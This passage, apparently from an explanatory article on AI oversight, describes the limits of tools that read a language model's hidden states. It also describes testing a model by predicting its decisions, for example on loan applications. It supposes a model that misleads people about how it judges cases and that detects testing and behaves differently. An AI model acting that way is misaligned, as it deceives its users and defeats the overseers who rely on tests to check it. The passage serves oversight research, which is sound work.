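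Reading long transcripts also takes a lot of computation. One reader writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so its developers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators have to choose which tokens to examine, and they may choose the wrong ones. Newer readers can process more at once. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives hidden states from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript. Like most explanation methods, all of these readers also need access to the model's internals.

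People without access to a model's hidden states can still test what it has taught them by predicting its decisions on new cases. If it has misled them about how it judges loan applications, they will predict its decisions on new applications badly. This test works for honest mistakes as well as deception, and requires only the ability to run the model. It fails if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, which is when examining its hidden states would be most useful.
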